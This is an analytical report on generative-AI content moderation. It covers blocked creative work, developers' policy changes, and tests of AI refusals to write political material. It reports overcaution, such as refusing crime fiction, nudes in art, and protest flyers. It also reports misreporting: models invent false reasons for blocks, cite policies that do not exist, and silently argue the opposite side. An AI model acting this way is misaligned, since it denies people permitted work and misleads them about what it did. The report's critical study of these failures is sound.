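Some subscribers thought that this had already happened. *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'* (Novak, 2026) describes consumer complaints about Grok that the technology site Gizmodo requested from the US Federal Trade Commission. The agency had 873 complaints that mentioned Grok and released 153 of them. Many were about cancelling a subscription or getting fewer generations than promised, but some objected to moderation.

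A subscriber in Minnesota complained in May that Grok was blocking nearly every video prompt. He said that when he retried prompts that had worked before, using the same pictures, it blocked every one. He called this a "bait and switch". His complaint doesn't describe the pictures, so it's impossible to tell whether the prompts were wrongly blocked or should have been blocked all along. Either way, he may have a fair grievance about the money, because the service changed after he paid for it.

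A user in Texas wanted to make fully explicit, "uncensored" deepfakes. If they showed real people who hadn't agreed, Grok was right to refuse.

The strongest complaint of wrongful blocking came from a New Jersey user in their twenties who had been writing fiction with Grok since late December. By May, according to the complaint, Grok was refusing to write scenes in which a character planned a kidnapping or stole a college fund for a crime, and was lecturing the user on morality. Such scenes are common in crime novels and have no real victims.

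Novak could not verify the complaints, and nobody outside the agency knows how it chose the 153, so the complaints can't show how often Grok blocks harmless work. One complaint alleged the opposite problem, that Grok had produced disturbing images without a prompt, including one of a child being harmed. Still, if the New Jersey account is accurate, Grok was refusing to write fictional kidnappings in May, and its website was still hosting sexual deepfakes of real women in June. Writing stories and hosting images involve different safeguards, so xAI could have relaxed its limits on stories without weakening its limits on images.

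## Blocked creative work and how developers have changed their rules

The New Jersey writer whose kidnapping scenes Grok refused had a common complaint. The most detailed study of it, the University of Chicago's *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), examined the rules of 14 generators and Reddit posts by users of six of them, using material from 2024. Developers have since loosened some of the rules that annoyed people most, but they have published almost nothing that shows whether they now block legitimate work less often.

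### Rules and appeals at 14 generators

All 14 generators came from US companies, and they included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Midjourney and Adobe's Firefly. The researchers collected most of the rules in September 2024 and found them spread across 44 web pages. Only Civitai set out all its rules on forbidden content in one place. Someone who wanted to know whether another generator allowed images of severed limbs might have had to search its terms of service, usage policy and several help pages.

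Thirteen of the 14 forbade the same four broad kinds of material: harmful content, violations of other people's rights, misleading content, and sexual or violent content. The ban on sexual or violent content causes the most trouble for fiction and art. Social networks often let adults filter this content for themselves, but many of the generators banned it for everyone.

Twelve of the 14 told users that they were ultimately liable for their prompts, the results and what they did with them. Thirteen also disclaimed responsibility for the safety of the results, often because generators are unpredictable. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if the developer can't predict a picture, users certainly can't, since they have never seen the training data or the filter's settings. It is fair to hold users responsible for requesting a fake nude, but much less fair to hold them responsible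 when random noise produces a forbidden picture from an innocent prompt, unless they then share it.

Only five of the 14 developers clearly described a way to appeal without legal action, and most of those appeals were for restricted accounts, not for blocked prompts or deleted pictures. DreamStudio, which blurred pictures it considered inappropriate, advised unhappy users to try a different prompt. Six developers described a way to report copyright infringement, but only five explained how to report harmful results in general.

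A developer can reasonably refuse to have a person review every blocked picture, because there are too many and most users can reword a prompt in seconds. These reasons don't apply to account suspensions, which are rarer and harm the user far more.

### What users described on Reddit

In October 2024, Gao and colleagues searched seven Reddit forums for words such as "censor", "block" and "refuse". They discarded irrelevant results, leaving 1,123 posts, and randomly selected 130 of these, along with 3,839 comments. At least two researchers labelled each post and comment by theme, and they stopped finding new themes about halfway through. The second column below shows how many of the six generators had users who reported each failure.

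| Failure | Generators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts blocked | 5 | Midjourney rejected "cutting board" in a prompt for a kitchen |
| Similar prompts treated differently | 5 | Copilot refused a wedding of Batman and Catwoman but drew one of Nightwing and Starfire |
| Fiction and art judged without context | 6 | Claude would not write about a bank robber who kicks puppies |
| Missing or false explanations | 5 | ChatGPT could give no reason for withholding one of four sketches of foxes |
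| Vague rules | 3 | A Midjourney user couldn't tell whether the rule on nudity covered a man's chest |
| Slow or useless appeals | 3 | A user waited five months for OpenAI to restore an account |

A filter that searches for forbidden words will always block the cutting board. Other blocks came from caution about a whole subject. Gemini blocked one user's prompt for a picture of a mother and child until the user removed the child from it. Developers fear failing to block sexual images of children more than almost any other failure, so they have reason to be strict whenever a child appears, but this also blocks harmless family portraits.

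Filters affect users' work beyond the pictures they block. One ChatGPT user complained of using up much of their message allowance by rewriting a message ten times to find the word that had triggered the filter. A former DALL-E user described thinking of a prompt but not trying it for fear of another warning, and a developer's count of blocked requests would not include that prompt.

The two comic-book weddings show how inconsistent results make users suspicious. All four characters belong to the same publisher, so copyright law can't explain the difference, but chance or a filter that lists only the most famous names could. Users often preferred a more sinister explanation. When DALL-E rejected prompts naming Elon Musk and the podcaster Joe Rogan but accepted other well-known people, one user blamed the developers' personal bias. The study doesn't confirm this, but OpenAI had given the user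 no way to rule it out.

Gao and colleagues found that many of the blocks behind complaints about context broadly matched the written rules, and that users thought the rules should work differently for fiction and art. One user pointed out that a story set in medieval times will probably contain fighting. Others noted that network television shows the kind of material their generator had blocked. A more accurate filter wouldn't help these users, because it would only enforce the same rules more reliably.

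A better filter also wouldn't help a ChatGPT user whose hero recovered from every setback with great courage and became a role model to everyone, because no filter had blocked the fight scene. The researchers attribute results like this to the training that teaches models to give widely acceptable answers. The writer gets a dull story, with no error message and no refusal to appeal against.

When a separate filter withholds a picture, the chatbot usually has no access to the filter's reasoning, so if the user asks what went wrong, it makes up a plausible explanation. Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all reported nonsensical answers. Gemini declined to write a script for a relaxation video with hypnosis and finger snaps, saying that this could be dangerous and needed a professional. A false explanation can be worse than none because the user may waste an hour changing the wrong part of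 the prompt.

For all six generators, the researchers also found users' examples of filters blocking pornography, scams or hate speech. Users of three generators praised the rules. One user was glad that, when they were a teenager, nobody could have faked pictures as evidence of adultery.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the filters stopped malicious requests "pervasively", but Reddit posts can't establish this because people rarely complain when a filter misses their malicious request. Direct tests are better evidence, and Cheng and colleagues found many misses when they compared image models from about the same period.

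By contrast, the sample probably overrepresents wrongful blocks, because every post came from somebody who chose to write and the search terms favoured people with a grievance. The researchers couldn't check the original prompts in the developers' records, so a poster who left out an incriminating detail would have looked innocent. Coverage of the generators was also very uneven. The ChatGPT forum supplied 54% of the comments, while Perplexity contributed a single post. Like the app reviews, the study is good evidence that these failures happen but weak evidence of how often.

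### Complaints since 2024

Similar complaints have continued. In July 2025 Incorporated Etincelles (2025) complained on Adobe's support forum, in *Error one or more words violate our user guidelines?*, that the company had blocked a prompt that began "The landscape of a dream". An Adobe community manager apologised the next day and tried the prompt. This was better service than most of the Reddit users described, but it came only after an angry customer posted in public.

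In the Google developer forum thread *Omni Flash video generation is currently not usable as a serious creative workflow tool*, a reply said Google could not comment on why it was blocking certain videos. The reply referred users to the company's general policy and gave them a way to request refunds. A marketer then wrote that the generator had refused to show a fictional character getting married.

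A refund is fair to users who paid and got nothing, but it doesn't help them write a prompt that works. Google may be withholding the reason for a block because a precise explanation would teach other people how to get around the filter. That is a good reason not to explain why a request for fake nudes was blocked, but a weak one when the request was for a wedding scene.

Developers can also change a filter's effects without changing its rules. In *Full responses now get erased instead of stopping generation*, a writer who had used Google's AI Studio for more than a year reported that the service used to stop at a forbidden passage and leave the earlier text on the screen. The user could then reword the next message and continue the story. After the change, the same forbidden sentence made the service erase the whole response, including several paragraphs of permitted text.

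Kaiber's *Why Was My Generation Blocked Due to Content Moderation?* warns users of its video and image tools that they may get a moderation message "even if nothing appears inappropriate", because AI models don't fully understand context. It lists national flags and text that the AI can't read among the common triggers, and invites puzzled users to contact support.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers put all their rules on one page, publish any list of banned words, and tell users which rule the filter applied and at what stage. They also suggest using warnings, blurring or a modified result when the filter is likely to be wrong. Earlier research they cite found that people dislike unexplained refusals most and are happier when the system completes a related task instead.

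Publishing the list of blocked words would help the person with the cutting board, but it would also help people find synonyms that get around the filter. Telling users which rule a prompt broke seems a better compromise. Changing a result can amount to refusing the request, as with the horror director's tidy battlefield, so users should be notified when it happens.

### Thirteen queer artists and two OpenAI models

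In *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) observed blocks more directly because they recorded what people typed. They gave 13 queer artists in the United States free access to GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 in early 2024. The group included poets, painters, sculptors, textile artists, a performance artist and fan fiction writers. Each week for five weeks, the researchers held two online workshops on the same theme, and each artist could attend one of them. Before most workshops, the artists made slides about their experiences with the models, which the group then discussed.

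Several of the artists ran into limits on depicting the human body. One digital artist asked DALL-E 3 for a female sphinx in the style of Gustave Moreau, a nineteenth-century symbolist painter, and complained that she could not get a proper one because the filters censored bare breasts. Another artist found that scenes with women were harder to generate. A rule against sexual content can have this effect if the filter treats women's bodies as more sexual than men's.

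An artist whose work is homoerotic asked GPT-4 for a love poem and got language that reminded him of "the most closeted poet I've ever read". When he asked for something more explicit, GPT-4 refused. He then tried to make 24 pictures with the prompt "intimacy". A filter blocked five of them, and none of the others showed a same-sex couple. An appeal could at most have recovered the five blocked pictures. The others probably lacked same-sex couples because of the training data or later adjustments to the model.

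The models also seemed to avoid gloomy content. One artist asked for a tornado and received one with butterflies, and two others found that GPT-4 softened their letters. The ChatGPT hero who always recovered is a similar example.

The artists developed ways around the filter. One replaced human lovers with "two loaves of bread" in the style of Tom of Finland, a homoerotic cartoonist. Others simply repeated the prompt. The artist who wanted a sphinx got a picture on her third attempt after two rejections. If a filter blocks a prompt two times out of three, and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one picture in three attempts is

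1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%.

Repeating a request works equally well for someone who wants a forbidden picture. A developer can discourage this by suspending accounts that have too many requests blocked, but the artist with the sphinx could then be suspended too.

The artists sent 2,092 prompts to DALL-E 3, and its filter rejected 401, or 19%. This rate doesn't show how often queer artists lose legitimate work, because many of the participants were deliberately trying to break the models and one person sent 713 of the prompts. Of the 2,092 attempts, 1,499 used a prompt that appeared more than once. The researchers also used Microsoft's business service, whose filters may have differed from those in ChatGPT. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether other artists with similar subjects would have had fewer rejections.

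The study is more persuasive about the kind of work a broad rule excludes. Erotic poetry and nude painting are old art forms, and a community whose art has often been banned has good reason to notice when a popular tool blocks them.

One alternative is to base the rules on consent. Filters would then block pictures of real people who had not agreed to them, rather than sexual pictures in general. The invented sphinx, the love poem and the loaves of bread would be allowed, and the fake nude of the woman on the train would not. Developers already apply part of this idea. Runway's *Usage Policy*, dated March 6, 2026, prohibits using another person's image, video or voice without permission. But it also prohibits adult nudity, with no exception for people who have consented or who don't exist.

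Consent can't be the only test, because a child can't validly consent to a sexual picture, and an adult's consent to being depicted doesn't mean that a twelve-year-old should see the result. The filter would also have to determine whether a face belongs to a real person, and a photograph usually doesn't show whether that person has agreed. For text and clearly invented figures, though, a consent rule would allow a lot of blocked work with little harm to anyone.

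### Why developers write broad rules

invideo (2026), which sells AI video tools, gives three reasons why video generators restrict mature material: legal liability, the demands of advertisers and business customers, and the terms on which developers license their training data. It calls the restriction "a business decision about risk, not a judgment about your film". A company in this market has an interest in making its rules sound impersonal, but the explanation is plausible. A developer can lose a large customer over one shocking clip. It will hardly notice the director who gives up and cancels his subscription.

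invideo adds that there is typically no human review. Practice varies, since Runway's policy describes a combination of automated systems and internal human review.

Child protection is the strongest reason for caution. Runway applies a stricter standard to all harmful or inappropriate content when a child appears, and it reports child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, announced a new tool for detecting this material and guidance for other developers. Tools like this might eventually allow looser rules elsewhere, because a developer that can detect abuse material accurately has less need to block every picture of a mother and child.

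Broad rules are also easier to enforce than fine distinctions. Adobe divides gore into mild, moderate and graphic, and considers whether a work is fine art, photography or education. This is closer to how film classifiers and museum curators judge work, and it would suit the horror director. But a filter can only exempt fine art if it can identify it, and people who want realistic gore for worse purposes will also call their pictures fine art.

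### OpenAI loosens its image rules

OpenAI made its best-known move away from blanket bans in March 2025, when it added image generation to GPT-4o. Jang (2025), the company's head of model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that OpenAI was giving up "blanket refusals" on sensitive subjects and would aim its rules more narrowly at pictures that could hurt people in the real world. She also wrote that AI company employees should not decide what people may create. Willison (2025), a software developer, called the relaxation notable and particularly praised that sentence.

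OpenAI began to let ChatGPT make pictures of public figures such as Donald Trump and Elon Musk, which it had previously blocked, and allowed public figures who objected to opt out, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* (2025). It also began to allow hateful symbols such as swastikas in educational or neutral contexts, provided that the picture did not clearly praise an extremist cause. This would help someone illustrating a history of the 1930s, because a filter that looked only for the symbol would treat their illustrations the same way as propaganda.

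The technology site BGR criticized the opt-out, asking where and how the people depicted were supposed to use it and why OpenAI had not announced it before launch. The Australian university UTS (2025) described a flood of pictures of public figures and warned that a more powerful and "less censored" tool would add to the fear of deepfakes.

Under an opt-out rule, any user can depict a politician until he opts out, even if he has never heard of the system. An opt-in rule, such as the one OpenAI adopted for living people in Sora 2 six months later, protects him automatically but also blocks satire.

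Users and rivals both seem to have influenced OpenAI's decision to loosen its rules. Users had been complaining for years, as the Reddit posts show. The Decoder notes that competitors such as xAI imposed fewer restrictions, which may have pressured OpenAI to keep pace. Jang presented the change as a matter of principle. All of these explanations could be true, and the prospect of attracting customers may have made the principle easier to believe in.

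OpenAI has not published a before-and-after comparison of wrongful blocks. The company claimed a million new users in one hour after the launch, but the new generator was also much better at realistic pictures and readable text, so people may not have come for the looser rules. Independent tests provide weak evidence of improvement. GPT Image 2 refused far fewer prompts in IMPLICIT-Bench than the older DALL-E 3 did in Cheng and colleagues' test, but the two tests used very different prompts.

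### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. According to TechSpot, he said this would not turn the chatbot into a pornography generator, and the company aimed to launch the feature in the first quarter of 2026. Such an adult mode might have given the homoerotic poet the help that GPT-4 refused.

OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode". A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality. He added that OpenAI still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right.

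In late March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely shelved its plan for an adult mode in ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that staff, advisers and investors had objected. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes the same newspaper on their concerns that a sexual chatbot could encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual material. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision.

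The mode still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests.

The objections apply more to a companion chatbot than to a tool for novelists. Readers can become attached to a character in a book, but a chatbot also replies to them at any hour and asks about their day. OpenAI could in principle allow explicit scenes in a manuscript and still forbid sexual conversation with the user. The distinction would be hard to enforce, because a user could present the conversation as fiction by adding dialogue tags such as "he said". OpenAI never released the mode, so there is no evidence from its use of either harm or benefit.

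An adult mode would require OpenAI to protect minors with a separate set of rules, and there is some evidence on whether it can. In January 2026 OpenAI began a worldwide rollout of software that predicts a user's age. In August it launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that this version has tighter limits on violence and explicit sexual or graphic content, among other things. Elgan regards the teen version as an admission that OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful for adults and chooses not to.

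Some of the protections for teenagers might also benefit adults, such as the rule against the chatbot suggesting that it has feelings for the user. But limits on violence that suit a thirteen-year-old would badly hamper many adult novelists, so a looser rule for adults isn't necessarily cynical.

Early tests of the teen version by Common Sense Media, a group that rates media for families, found that the promised safeguards weren't working properly, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. That strengthens the case for keeping an adult mode on hold. Mistaking an adult for a fifteen-year-old matters too, because the software will then block more of that adult's legitimate scenes. A full test of the age system would have to report how often it mistakes teenagers for adults and adults for teenagers.

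### Runway allows fictional violence

Runway's change in November 2026 is the most relevant to the horror director. Its March policy prohibited "graphic violence" and gore, including dismemberment, beheadings and exposed organs. Severed limbs in the mud were therefore against the rules, whatever the film was about. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' policies, found the March text still in place on October 21.

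Three weeks later the company announced that sword fights, gunfights and horror sequences were acceptable in fiction, as long as they were not meant to cause real-world harm. gen-ai.news' *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026) describes this as an effort to bring the written rules and the filters' behaviour closer together. Runway kept its limits on the sexualisation of minors, non-consensual scenarios and graphic gore without context.

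The director can now plan his battle with more confidence, but he still can't be sure that Runway will allow the severed limbs. "Without context" suggests that gore might be acceptable when the story needs it, but the March rule made no such exception, and gen-ai.news describes the harder limits as unchanged. He will have to try the scene to find out. A film crew can't easily work that way, because it may already have spent weeks on the shots before and after the one that Runway blocks.

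Runway also let users flag individual mistakes, whether the filter blocked a permitted scene or allowed a forbidden one. Under the March policy, users could report forbidden content and appeal a wrongful suspension by email, but the policy offered no appeal against a single wrongful block. The new flag provides useful feedback, but it is not a full appeal unless someone at Runway answers it and releases the clip. gen-ai.news similarly says that users' trust will depend on how quickly and openly the company acts on the reports.

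Users appear to have pushed for the change. gen-ai.news links it to filmmakers' frustration with filters they found inconsistent or too strict for genre work, and mentions no regulator or rights holder. Regulators and rights holders have mostly pushed for stricter limits. For example, Hollywood studios pressed ByteDance to protect their characters, and governments pressed xAI over Grok. Competition probably played some part too, since Runway presents creative freedom as part of what makes its tools valuable to creative people and brands.

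Runway has not published any measurement that would show whether the new rules work. The flags alone won't show this, because they will overrepresent wrongful blocks and underrepresent misses. They also won't include the requests that went smoothly, which are needed to calculate an error rate.

A fair test would run a fixed set of harmless genre scenes through the old filter and the new one, along with a second set of scenes that should remain forbidden. It would have to be fairly large. Suppose that the wrongful-block rate for such scenes fell from 4% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, with separate samples for each filter, Runway would need about

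(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

scenes for each. That is a modest number for a company that sells video generation.

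## Refusals to write political and controversial material

Runway's new rules allow violence against fictional characters, but political writing criticises real people, and in some countries critics can go to prison for it. A text generator may refuse to write a protest flyer because of a foreign law, to protect the user from that law, or simply to avoid controversy. Meta's Oversight Board and the think tank The Future of Free Speech have tested such refusals.

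### The Oversight Board's test

In March 2026 the Oversight Board sent seven requests to ten language models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support a leader. The other two asked for an argument justifying violence against an authority and for a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

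The Board used targets in ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. In each place the Board chose a named leader, an office, an institution and the government as a whole, and sent every request five times:

10 models × 7 requests × 10 jurisdictions × 4 targets × 5 repetitions = 14,000.

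Technical failures reduced the number of responses to 13,524. The Board switched off the extra safety filters that cloud providers offer, to test the models themselves. It counted flyers that praised their target or stayed neutral as refusals. Software sorted the responses, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

For flyers and limericks, the refusal rate was 14% for permissive jurisdictions and 34% for restrictive ones. After accounting for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The 95% interval is very wide, from 2.75 to 27.1, partly because each group contains only five jurisdictions.

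The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The model that the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4 was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of the requests but treated both groups alike, so its users can reasonably complain that it is too cautious in general, but not that it defers to repressive governments.

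The models refused flyers more often than limericks, with few exceptions. Unlike a limerick, which only mocks its target, a flyer can bring people out to protest. In one refusal, Claude Opus 4 wrote that a flyer against the Chinese government could "be used in ways I cannot predict or control". The same is true of a nonpolitical flyer, but the consequences are likely to be milder.

The results for named leaders show how uneven the refusals were. These are the numbers of flyer requests refused out of five:

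| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, US | 0 | 0 | 0 |
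| King Charles, UK | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models' refusals match each country's speech laws only roughly. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against Erdoğan, even though Turkey enforces its restrictions on political speech. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write flyers against Taiwan's president as often as it refused flyers against Erdoğan, although Taiwan protects political speech.

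Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate for critical material, above at least one of the countries that punish critics. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of these requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. The figures for Claude Opus 4 were 82.5% and 47.5%. Taiwanese law can't explain the high refusal rates. The models may have learned to treat anything connected with China's claim to the island as dangerous, but the Board did not test that.

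The models refused 41% of requests for opinions in both groups, so the gap between them disappeared. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to say there was no good reason to protest against the restrictive ones. Some of the advice against protest may reflect the risk to the user. The accompanying reasoning mentioned "risk" in 133 of the 232 responses advising against protest in restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive ones.

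Refusal rates for requests involving violence did not differ significantly either, at 94% for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, which never refused the ordinary criticism, also refused the fewest of these requests, at 72% and 73%. This resembles the trade-off that Cheng and colleagues found in image generators. However, some of the compliant answers were hardly dangerous. Gemini 3 Flash justified violence with standard ideas from political philosophy, such as the right to revolution and just war theory.

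### Why the models refused

The Board says it can't determine the cause. Propaganda in the training data is one possibility. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* paper that includes a case study of China's media. For the case study, researchers identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%.

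But propaganda should lead a model to write a flattering flyer rather than refuse to write one. Llama 4 Maverick also refused every flyer against Xi, though it had evidently not absorbed a favourable view of governments in restrictive jurisdictions. Whenever it answered whether a user should support an authority in one of these jurisdictions, it said no, nearly always citing human rights.

Safety training seems a likelier cause, perhaps combined with the training data. Developers train models to refuse requests that could get somebody hurt, and models will have learned from their training data that protesters in China or Thailand risk arrest. Together, these could produce refusals that nobody planned, and would explain why the models were more cautious about flyers than about limericks. The Board similarly suggests that weak associations in the training data explain some of the differences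 and that later training explains the more consistent ones. Nicolas Suzor, an Oversight Board member, writes that inadequate checking by companies, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the effects.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five identical requests about Xi and fulfilled the other two, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These results don't look much like the effect of a developer's rule against criticising particular leaders, because a firm rule should usually produce more consistent responses and a company-wide policy ought to cover both models. But models follow rules imperfectly, and developers can train two models differently, so this evidence doesn't exclude a deliberate choice or government pressure.

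The models may have refused in order to protect the user, which could also justify the refusals. The Board gives the example of a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants to protest against China or Saudi Arabia. Refusing to help this person restricts speech that is legal in Australia. But the flyer prompt began "There is a protest in", followed by the jurisdiction, and didn't say that the user was in Australia. Most people would picture someone about to hand out flyers in Bangkok or Riyadh. Adding a sentence about the user's location would show whether the refusals were meant to protect people there.

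If the refusals were meant to protect users from local laws, they are a crude way to do it. A Thai dissident who asks for a political flyer is probably a better judge of the danger than the model, and could be given the flyer with a warning. A refusal does nothing to protect an exile who is safe in Brisbane. Social media companies sometimes hide a post only in the country where the law forbids it, so at least people elsewhere can still read it.

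A model's explanation for a refusal doesn't establish the actual cause. Language models can cite policies that don't exist, just as chatbots invent reasons when a filter withholds a picture. Claude Sonnet 4 justified a refusal about Erdoğan by citing a ban on flyers against any political figure, "regardless of country", yet it wrote all five flyers against Trump. Gemini 3 Pro cited lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to a monarch, when it refused a flyer against the Thai king. Its reasoning mentioned such laws or other criminal penalties for almost all the requests about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs. This suggests that the model associated the requests with the law, but not that Google had instructed it to enforce the law.

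The Board's term "censorship-by-proxy", which doesn't require intent, fits Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick fairly well, because they withheld much more criticism of governments that punish critics. It doesn't fit Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast or GPT-5.2. The Board wants companies to publish their policies on government demands and to tell users when a country's law has affected an answer. Telling users would be hard if the refusals were an unintended result of training, since the company would first have to discover the effect.

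### How far the results reach

The Board tested only in English, with seven wordings and no follow-up questions. It used the interfaces that businesses build on, so people using the companies' own apps may get more or fewer refusals. The five restrictive jurisdictions also differ from the permissive ones in much more than their speech laws. Freedom House, which rates political freedom, classes all five as "not free", so the test can't separate the effect of a law from the effect of a government's general reputation for repression.

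Meta's funding of the Board is a concern because the test included a Meta model, Llama 4 Maverick. The money comes through an irrevocable trust that Meta doesn't control, and the Board says Meta had no role in the research. The Board also commissioned an independent review from a consultancy, Duco Advisors. The results show little sign of favouritism, since Llama 4 Maverick had one of the clearest gaps.

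A bigger problem is that developers have since replaced many of these models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a July test of how readily models assist with influence campaigns, included 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests to promote these claims and 70% of requests to promote harmless ones. Ten of the 19 models tested complied less often with the China requests than with the harmless ones, but the difference was under 10 percentage points. Anthropic may therefore have reduced the gap that the Board found, although promoting an accurate claim about Tiananmen is different from writing a flyer against Xi.

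Companies can also change a model's behaviour without replacing it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes moderation policies as opaque and frequently changing, and presents a system that repeats the same requests over time. Such testing would show whether the March gap lasted or was limited to that month's versions.

### The Future of Free Speech's tests

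The Future of Free Speech tested a different kind of request, mostly about disputes within democracies. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, February 2024) reports on five chatbots that each received 28 prompts on subjects such as abortion, transgender athletes and the origin of Covid-19. Ten prompts asked for the arguments that supporters of a view make, and 18 asked for a Facebook post promoting a view.

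On average, the chatbots refused 41% of the prompts. Three of the five refused more than half, while ChatGPT refused 29% and AI21 Labs' chatbot 7%. The chatbots refused 61% of the requests for Facebook posts and 6% of the requests for arguments. Claude wrote none of the 18 posts.

Some refusals were one-sided. Four of the five chatbots would write a post in favour of transgender women competing in women's tournaments but not one against it. In a 2023 poll that Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama cite, 69% of Americans thought transgender athletes should compete only on teams matching their birth gender. Refusing both posts would have been less useful but fairer.

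Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama also ran the prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text against the company's rules. It flagged one of the 28, although ChatGPT had refused eight. Most of those refusals were therefore probably wrong by OpenAI's own standard. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama call their evidence anecdotal, which is reasonable for so few prompts.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) ran a larger version for a report that also compares national AI laws. They gave 64 prompts to each of eight models. Refusal rates were 0% for Grok 4, 5% each for Llama 4 and Mistral Medium 3.1, 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 20% each for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 27% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 47% for Alibaba's Qwen3.

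Between the two tests, refusal rates fell from 64% to 27% for Anthropic, from 54% to 9% for Google and from 29% to 20% for OpenAI. The prompts had changed, so the comparison is rough, but Google's fall is too large to dismiss easily. Models still refused to write Facebook posts more often than arguments. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 42% of the requests for posts and none of the requests for arguments.

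Developers have some reason for this distinction, since someone running a network of fake accounts needs many posts and has much less use for a balanced summary. But refusing a single post about women's sport does little to stop such a network, and it denies help to a person who wants to express a common opinion under their own name.

The claim that outright refusal had become rare by October 2025 comes from a second test in Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues' report. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University, who ran the test, used AI models to turn 50 headlines from US news sites into 264 questions. They then asked GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to answer each question both "yes" and "no", and to write a social media post for each side. The models produced text for every request.

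The models sometimes argued for the opposite side from the one requested. When asked for a post answering "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote one answering "yes" 22% of the time, compared with 6% for Grok and 3% for Gemini. In one case, DeepSeek was asked to write a post claiming that China was destabilising the Middle East, and instead wrote that China "adheres strictly to international laws and norms". The user gets no notice of the change.

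Not every reversal was political. One question was whether event organisers should always prioritise safety, and DeepSeek wrote a post in favour of safety when asked for one against it. The models may also have misread some of the instructions, which were fairly complicated. Greene and Shapiro used GPT-4o to classify the posts. It was right 89% of the time when they checked it against human coders, so the differences between models are more reliable than the exact rates.

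The Board's 34% and Greene and Shapiro's complete absence of refusals don't necessarily conflict, because the Board deliberately chose half its targets from repressive states and Greene and Shapiro started with American headlines. If a share w of the requests in a test concern restrictive jurisdictions, the Board's averages imply an overall refusal rate of

(1 − w) × 14% + w × 34%.

If w is 10%, the total is 16%, and few people who saw that total would suspect a gap of 20 points. The tests also used different models and definitions. If a model wrote a flyer praising the target it was asked to criticise, the Board would count a refusal, while Greene and Shapiro would count a completed request with its position reversed. But in both sets of tests, Grok models refused no requests for ordinary political writing, and material intended for the public, such as a flyer or a Facebook post, met more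 resistance than other writing.
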